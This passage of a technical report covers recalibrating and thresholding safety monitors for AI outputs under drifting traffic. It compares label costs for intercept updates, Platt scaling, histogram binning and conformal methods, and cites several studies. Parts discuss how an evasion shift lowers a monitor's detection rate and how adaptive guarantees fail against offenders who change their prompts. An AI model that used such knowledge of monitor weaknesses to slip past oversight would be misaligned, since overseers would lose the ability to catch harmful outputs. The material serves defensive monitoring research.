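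### An experiment with limited labels

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) directly tested how many labels different updates need. The study used 68,682 students' answers from five US surveys between 2015 and 2023. About 10% of the students reported a suicide attempt in the past year. Ma and colleagues built a score from 14 other questions in the 2015 survey and applied it unchanged to the four later ones. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023.

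They then updated the score with random samples of 250 to 4,000 students, chosen regardless of whether they had reported an attempt, much as a uniform audit would choose outputs. They counted the result as closely calibrated if the new intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows how often each update met this rule in 50 repetitions with 1,000 labels.

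| Survey | Median attempts in the sample | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 101 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 114 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 103 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 labels, which included between 157 and 225 attempts, intercept-only updates met the rule in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

Refitting on 250 labels made the score worse than leaving it alone, lowering the AUROC by about 0.04 and raising the Brier score in every survey. The samples contained only 19 to 27 attempts, while the model had more than 30 coefficients. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, changing only the intercept gave a better AUROC and Brier score than refitting. Stronger penalties on large coefficients did not solve the problem.

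Newer data didn't guarantee good calibration either. Ma and colleagues also built three models, each from an entire survey of more than 10,000 students, and applied each model to the next survey. Only one met the rule.

Intercept-only updates suited the drift in these surveys because the old score's slope was between 0.99 and 1.01 in every later survey, so estimating a new slope could only add error. But in the evasion example, the slope had to fall to 0.61, and changing only the intercept made the high band's score worse.

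Unnecessary updates also did harm. In 2021 the original score already met the rule, but updating the intercept with 1,000 labels made it fail in 16% of repetitions. A developer should therefore check whether the intercept is clearly different from zero before changing it.

The success rates in the table are probably too high for a developer who updates a score once. Ma and colleagues divided each survey into five parts, fitted a separate update for each part using a sample from the other four, and judged all the predictions together, so errors in the five updates would have partly cancelled out. By Pavlou and colleagues' figures, a single intercept update based on the numbers of attempts in the table would land within 0.10 of the right value about 54% to 62% of the time. With 157 to 225 attempts, that rises to about 70% to 79%. Reaching 95% would take about 560 finds.

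### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning

Engineers often recalibrate machine-learning scores with standard methods such as Platt scaling and histogram binning. Platt scaling, when applied to log-odds, is the same as updating the intercept and slope. Histogram binning groups outputs by score and replaces each score with the share of audited outputs in its group that were bad.

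Isotonic regression also produces groups, but it sets their boundaries based on the data. The analyst sorts the audited outputs from lowest to highest score, then merges any group that has a larger share of bad outputs than the group above it with that group. The merging continues until the share never falls as scores rise.

The next table shows how many uniform audits each method would need in the running example to estimate a band's corrected log-odds with a standard error of 0.10. The figures come from the same large-sample theory as the intercept formula.

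| Method | High band | Middle band | Low band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 228,000 | 150,000 | 702,000 |
| Histogram binning, one group per band | 267,000 | 338,000 | 1,000,000 |

An intercept-only update uses every bad output found in the audits to correct every band. Histogram binning corrects each band using only the bad outputs found in that band, and uniform audits find one in the low band only about once in 10,000 audited outputs. Platt scaling also shares evidence between bands, but the low band lies at the far end of the fitted line, where a small error in the slope has a large effect. With only three possible scores, isotonic regression would give the same results as histogram binning, unless chance put the bands' shares of bad outputs in the wrong order.

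Small samples can make the two grouping methods fail badly. On average, 2,000 uniform audits would include about three outputs from the high band. With exactly three, that band's new score would be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The sample would also have an 82% chance of containing no bad outputs from the low band, in which case the low band's new score would be zero.

If the monitor gives finely graded scores, isotonic regression also improves more slowly with more labels than Platt scaling or histogram binning with fixed groups. Its error is typically inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of labels, so it needs eight times as many labels to halve the error, while the other two methods need four times as many.

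The grouping methods have the advantage of not assuming a straight line. After the evasion, Platt scaling would give the high band a score of about 11%, although 9.1% of its outputs are bad. More audits would not remove that error, but with enough of them histogram binning would give the correct score.

A developer can also use histogram binning on the flagged outputs alone. For the high band, 427 audits give a standard error of 0.10, and auditors who read 2,000 outputs a day already get through that many in a morning. If the same shift in log-odds applied to every band, those 427 audits would be enough to correct the whole monitor, but evasion shifts some bands more than others.

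### Setting a threshold with good outputs only

A threshold that guarantees a false-positive rate needs no finds at all. The method that Gao describes requires at least

*m* = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

independent good cases, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The formula generalizes the earlier calculation of 59 cases for a 5% limit. At 95% confidence, a 10% limit takes 29 good cases, a 1% limit takes 299 and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

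With fewer cases, the method gives no usable threshold. In one of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, only 23 independent good cases were available, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its false-positive rate was zero but it also detected nothing.

With only the minimum number of good cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which is very cautious. With 2,995 good cases, the false-positive rate would average about 0.033%, a third of the 0.1% limit, and the monitor would miss some bad outputs that a lower threshold would catch. More good cases allow a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, for example, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score among 372 good cases.

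At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 2,998 outputs contains about 2,995 good ones. Labelling all 2,998 would take the auditors a day and a half, but they could audit far fewer because only the highest score among the good outputs matters. The developer could draw 3,010 random outputs, a few extra to allow for bad ones, and have auditors read them from the highest score down until they reached a good one. If the monitor gave finely graded scores, this would probably take only a handful of audits.

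The guarantee holds only for traffic that resembles the sample, and Gao's 10% threshold failed when the tasks changed. Measuring the detection rate still requires finding bad outputs through audits. If the rate is about 60%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 96 bad outputs, which means auditing about 96,000 uniformly sampled outputs in the running example.

### What each method costs

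In the table below, "M" marks numbers from an experiment or simulation. The others are calculations, mostly the number of finds divided by the base rate. The ranges for Pavlou and colleagues' standard errors cover models with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.85.

| Method and target | Values fitted | Finds needed | Uniform audits at 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% | 1 | None (2,995 good outputs) | 3,328 | 3,026 | 2,998 |
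| Intercept, standard error 0.10 | 1 | 115–146 (M) | 1,150–1,460 (M) | 11,500–14,600 | 115,000–146,000 |
| Intercept, Ma and colleagues' rule in at least 92% of runs | 1 | 157–225 (M) | 2,000 (M) | 15,700–22,500 | 157,000–225,000 |
| Intercept and slope, standard error 0.10 for each | 2 | 130–453 (M) | 1,300–4,530 (M) | 13,000–45,300 | 130,000–453,000 |
| Calibration curve or isotonic regression, clinical rule | Varies | At least 200 (M) | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
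| Refit with ten coefficients, slope within 0.15 of 1 in 90% of runs | 11 | About 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Histogram binning, ten groups, standard error 0.10 in each | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The targets differ, so the table doesn't show that refitting is better than histogram binning. A refit can have the right slope on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of output, while the binning target applies to every group separately. The refit figure is for a model with only ten coefficients, and a probe may have thousands. The clinical rule for curves comes from studies of common diseases, and the running example's low band would need far more than 200 finds.

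At 2,000 audits a day and a base rate of 0.1%, labelling enough outputs to set the threshold takes a day and a half. Estimating an intercept with a standard error of 0.10 takes 58 to 73 days, and histogram binning with ten groups takes 500 days. Auditing the score bands at different rates would shorten the longer waits, but if traffic changes every few weeks, many of the labels will be out of date before the developer has enough of them.

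## Can a threshold be adjusted continuously with a guarantee?

A developer can move the threshold slightly after each audit instead of waiting months for enough labels to recalibrate. Some methods for doing this keep the long-run error rate close to a target however the traffic changes. They work well for false alarms, because auditors who read every flagged output see every false alarm. They are much weaker for missed bad outputs, and the long-run average can be on target even if the monitor catches nothing for weeks.

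### Guarantees for unchanged traffic

Conformal risk control uses labelled data to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate within a limit on average. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to limit false alarms. Given *n* labelled good cases, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(false alarms among the *n* cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

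With 9,999 good cases and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. Conformal risk control needs at least 999 good cases for that limit, compared with 2,995 for the method that Gao describes, but its guarantee is weaker. Gao's method meets the limit with 95% confidence, while conformal risk control meets it only on average over the samples a developer might draw. With 999 cases and finely graded scores, there is a 37% chance that the true rate of flagging good cases exceeds 0.1%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that meets the limit with a chosen probability.

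A second model, the verifier, scored a language model's unfinished output at each step, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time a score crossed the threshold. The limit on the alarm rate applied to whole outputs, so it held whether or not alarms at different steps were independent, and there was no need to convert a rate per step into a rate per task.

They compared the single threshold with two versions of the e-valuator, a sequential test related to the betting tests described earlier. An e-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step and tracks how much better the scores so far fit unsafe outputs than safe ones. In one test, the monitors checked for wrong solutions to maths problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as one e-valuator.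 The other e-valuator caught more at low limits, but it broke the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral-7B. The single threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, much earlier than either e-valuator.

On harmful text, the results depended on the verifier. The monitors caught almost all the harmful outputs in one data set, where the verifier had been trained on the training split, but fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a red-team collection, where the verifier was a general safety classifier. The Mistral-7B tests used limits from 5% to 50%, so they don't show how the methods compare at 0.1%.

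The same formula can limit missed detections if the developer uses bad cases instead of good ones. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models with such a guarantee. In the running example, missing at most 10% of bad outputs would mean flagging the middle band as well, or 21,879 outputs a day.

### Guaranteeing a budget or an accuracy

In a two-stage monitor, a low-compute probe scores every input and a larger model, the expert, rechecks some of them. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) guarantee either the share of inputs sent to the expert or the accuracy of the whole system. They train a second probe to predict how much the expert would improve on the first probe's score, and send an input to the expert if this prediction exceeds a threshold.

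To guarantee a budget, the method tests candidate thresholds in order, starting with the one that uses the expert least. A threshold passes if the data rule out, at a significance level such as 10%, that it would exceed the budget. The method stops at the first threshold that fails, then chooses the passing threshold that performed best on separate data.

Pona and colleagues tried this on four data sets of high-stakes and low-stakes requests, with 793 examples for choosing thresholds and 793 for evaluation. With a strong expert and a budget of 35%, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than sending the expert a fixed share of inputs, chosen because the probe was least certain about them. When the expert was worse than the probe on average, their method used it on only about 35% of inputs, even with a budget of 80%.

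They also aimed for an accuracy of at least 80%, with at most a 10% chance of falling short. The next table compares their method, over 500 random splits, with simply accepting thresholds that reached 80% on the calibration data.

| | With statistical tests | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that fell short of 80% accuracy | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
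| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The guarantee more than doubled the use of the expert, and in a third of trials the method found no threshold it could certify.

Half the inputs in these data sets were high-stakes, but in the running example a monitor that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, so an accuracy guarantee would be useless there. The budget guarantee is more useful to a developer, who can recheck it every day without labels by counting the inputs sent to the second stage.

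The guarantees in both papers rely on the assumption that new traffic resembles the calibration data. Reweighting old labels can extend such guarantees to different traffic, but only if the weights are accurate, and they were often inaccurate in Leong's tests.

### Adjusting after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption. Their method produces prediction sets, like the ones Leong tried to repair, and aims for a chosen share α of them to miss the true answer. After each answer arrives, it changes the level that it uses to build the next set:

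new level = old level + γ × (α − error).

The error is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level produces larger sets, which miss less often.

A developer can use the same rule to control false alarms. The level is then the share of recent good outputs that should score above the threshold, and an error is a false alarm. Suppose the target is 10% and the step size γ is 0.05. A false alarm lowers the level from 10% to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, or 5.5%, which raises the threshold. The table follows three outputs with this step size and with 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used.

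| Event | Level, γ = 0.005 | Level, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm | 9.55% | 5.5% |
| No false alarm | 9.60% | 6.0% |
| No false alarm | 9.65% | 6.5% |

Nine outputs without a false alarm cancel the effect of one false alarm, so the level stops moving on average only when one output in ten is a false alarm.

The level also can't drift away indefinitely. If it falls below zero, the threshold is higher than any score, so false alarms stop and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the reverse happens. Because the level stays in a narrow range, its rises and falls must nearly cancel out, which gives the guarantee

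|share of errors − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γ*T*),

where α₁ is the starting level and *T* is the number of labels. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the share of errors is certain to be within 1 percentage point of the target after 18,100 labels. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it covers an adversary too.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on forecasts of how much 12 share prices would fluctuate. A fixed level clearly failed for at least four of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, error rates over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance would produce.

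Only a flagged output can be a false alarm, so a developer whose auditors read every flagged output has all the labels the rule needs to control false alarms as a share of traffic. That share is almost the same as the false-positive rate when 99.9% of outputs are good.

However, controlling false alarms doesn't maintain the detection rate. In the evasion example, the monitor still raises 999 false alarms a day, so the rule wouldn't change the threshold even as the detection rate fell from 60% to 10%.

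### Fast and slow steps

A step size that works for a 10% target can be far too large for a 0.1% target. With γ = 0.005, a single false alarm would lower the level from 0.1% to −0.4%, and the monitor would flag nothing for about the next 800 outputs.

Smaller steps reduce chance variation in the false-positive rate but make the threshold slower to adapt. Suppose the running example's monitor gave finely graded scores, auditors read each flag at once, and an update to the AI system multiplied the false-positive rate at every threshold by 15, the largest increase that Shire and Kim found. The table shows how much the false-positive rate would vary by chance before the update (one standard deviation, relative to the target) and how many extra false alarms would occur before the threshold adapted.

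| Step size | Chance variation | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 22% | 9 |
| 0.00001 | 7% | 93 |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 933 |

The threshold adapts much more slowly when the false-positive rate falls than when it rises. After a rise, the rule with the middle step size would correct 90% of the error within about 15,000 outputs, or 22 minutes of traffic. If an update divided the false-positive rate by 15, the same correction would take about 3.5 million outputs, or three and a half days, because each output without a false alarm lowers the threshold only slightly. In the meantime, the monitor would miss attacks it could have caught.

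The best step size depends on how fast conditions change. In a simplified model of changing conditions, El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, derive

best γ = √(2 × average change in the ideal level before the label arrives).

An average change of 0.0001 in the ideal level gives a step size of 0.014, and an average change of 0.01 gives a step size of 0.14. This is only a rough guide, because a developer can't observe the ideal level. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that adapts to shifts of unknown size and limits the error over both short and long periods.

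### A correct average can hide a bad month

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only the long-run average false-positive rate. Suppose the rate is 0.4% for a week and the monitor then flags nothing for three weeks. The four-week average is exactly 0.1%. But in the first week the monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day, twice as many as the auditors can read. Over the next three weeks it would miss all 21,000 bad outputs, including 12,600 it would normally flag.

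El Halabi and Brandt therefore also report the worst error rate over any 100 or 250 consecutive predictions. A developer could similarly check the daily count of false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the count should usually be within about 60 of 999, so a day with 4,000 or none would stand out.

### Online Platt scaling and calibeating

A developer can also update the scores themselves after every label. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) do this in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* by adjusting the calibration intercept and slope. They prove that the gap between the method's total loss and that of the best fixed intercept and slope chosen in hindsight grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. The proof assumes that all scores are between 1% and 99%, so it doesn't cover the running example's low band, which contains 98% of the traffic.

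In one simulation, the share of positive cases fell gradually from 95% to 5%. The original model became more and more wrong, while the updated scores followed the change. In another, the cases drifted so far from the training data that the original model's predictions were the opposite of the truth. The method made the slope negative, which reversed the ranking.

For cases where no intercept and slope fit well, Gupta and Ramdas add calibeating, a method Foster and Hart developed in *Calibeating* to improve an existing forecaster. The simplest version is histogram binning, updated after every label. If 85% of the cases with forecasts between 70% and 80% have been positive so far, the next forecast in that range becomes 85%. On four public data sets, with and without artificial drift, the combined method had a lower calibration error than Platt scaling alone, whether they fitted the Platt scaling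 once, refitted it at intervals or updated it continuously.

They used ten groups of equal width. In the running example, the middle and low bands would both fall in the group below 10% and get a score of 0.04%, although 1.5% of the middle band is bad. A monitor's developer would need much narrower groups at low scores.

### Calibration against an adversary

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts even if an adversary decides what happens, but the forecaster has to make some random choices. Without them, the adversary can wait for each forecast and make the event happen only if the forecast is 50% or less. Events forecast at 30% would then always happen, and events forecast at 70% never would. If the forecaster instead chooses randomly between two nearby values, such as 35% and 45%, the adversary knows the chance of each but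 not which one the forecaster will pick.

Gupta and Ramdas combine this kind of randomization with online Platt scaling and prove that

expected calibration error ≤ ε/2 + 2 ÷ (ε√*T*),

where ε is the width of the groups. With ten groups and a million labels, the limit is 7 percentage points. The auditors in the running example would need 500 days to supply that many labels. Meanwhile, a monitor that scored every output at zero would have a calibration error of only 0.1 percentage points, so the guarantee is far too loose for events this rare. Better methods could not shrink the error much faster. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that an error proportional to 1/√*T* is the best possible in general.

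A forecaster can be calibrated and useless, like the monitor that scores every output at 0.1%. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day. When Gupta and Ramdas ran a randomized method on historical rainfall data without any other information, it predicted the average.

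Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and separating likely events from unlikely ones. Lower scores are better, and their rain forecasters score 0 and 0.25. In the running example, scoring every output at 0.1% gives a Brier score of 0.00100, while the calibrated three-band monitor gets 0.00077.

### Partial and delayed labels

The methods so far need a label after every output, unless they control only false alarms. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most research assumes these labels are available, and relaxes the assumption by using the label only when the prediction set contains it. But auditors in the running example label at most 0.2% of outputs, and a developer who wants to control misses has to rely on random audits.

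Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, describe a method that randomly either produces a prediction set or requests the label for each input. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it produces are right. The method keeps a running score for many possible thresholds, updates every score when a label arrives, and favours the thresholds that would have done best. Over *T* inputs, it requests labels for a share of *T*^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by at most a multiple of that share.

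At a million outputs a day, 2,000 labels a day would match that share over 125 days. With 32 candidate thresholds, the shortfall in coverage over the whole period would be at most 0.9 percentage points. Under adaptive conformal inference, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, so ten times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The same increase only roughly halves the limit for Skalse and colleagues' method.

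Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller prediction sets than their method at the same coverage. They call the gap surprisingly small, since their method received only about 5% of the labels. Their guarantee assumes the whole stream of inputs is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover offenders who change their prompts after seeing which ones a monitor blocks.

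Delay also weakens the guarantees. El Halabi and Brandt show that adaptive conformal inference with a delay of τ steps behaves like τ copies, each updated on only one label in τ, so the limit on the error is τ times as large. With a delay of 100 outputs, the earlier example would need 1.8 million labels instead of 18,100. In practice, the harm depends on how quickly conditions change. A delay of ten steps matters a great deal if the pattern of errors lasts only a few steps, but little if it lasts hundreds.

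Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, add a limit on how many cases can await a label at once. Their method randomly decides which cases to follow and for how long, then weights each label it receives in inverse proportion to its chance of arriving. If labels take up to *d* steps to arrive and at most *K* cases can await one at once, the gap between the average error and its target after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to (*d*/*T*)^(*K*/(*K*+1)), compared with *d*/*T* when there is no limit.

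| Cases open at once | Size of the gap, apart from constants, for *d* = 100 and *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.00025 |
| No limit | 0.0001 |

Following nine cases at a time is therefore almost as good as following all of them, and a developer with 2,000 open audits would lose almost nothing to the capacity limit. The delay is the larger problem. If audits in the running example took up to a day, *d* would be a million outputs, and after a year Wang and Simeone's limit on the gap would still be at least 1.8 percentage points. Bad outputs make up only 0.1% of the traffic, so if the developer were controlling missed bad outputs as a share of all traffic, a guarantee this loose would hold even if the monitor missed every one.
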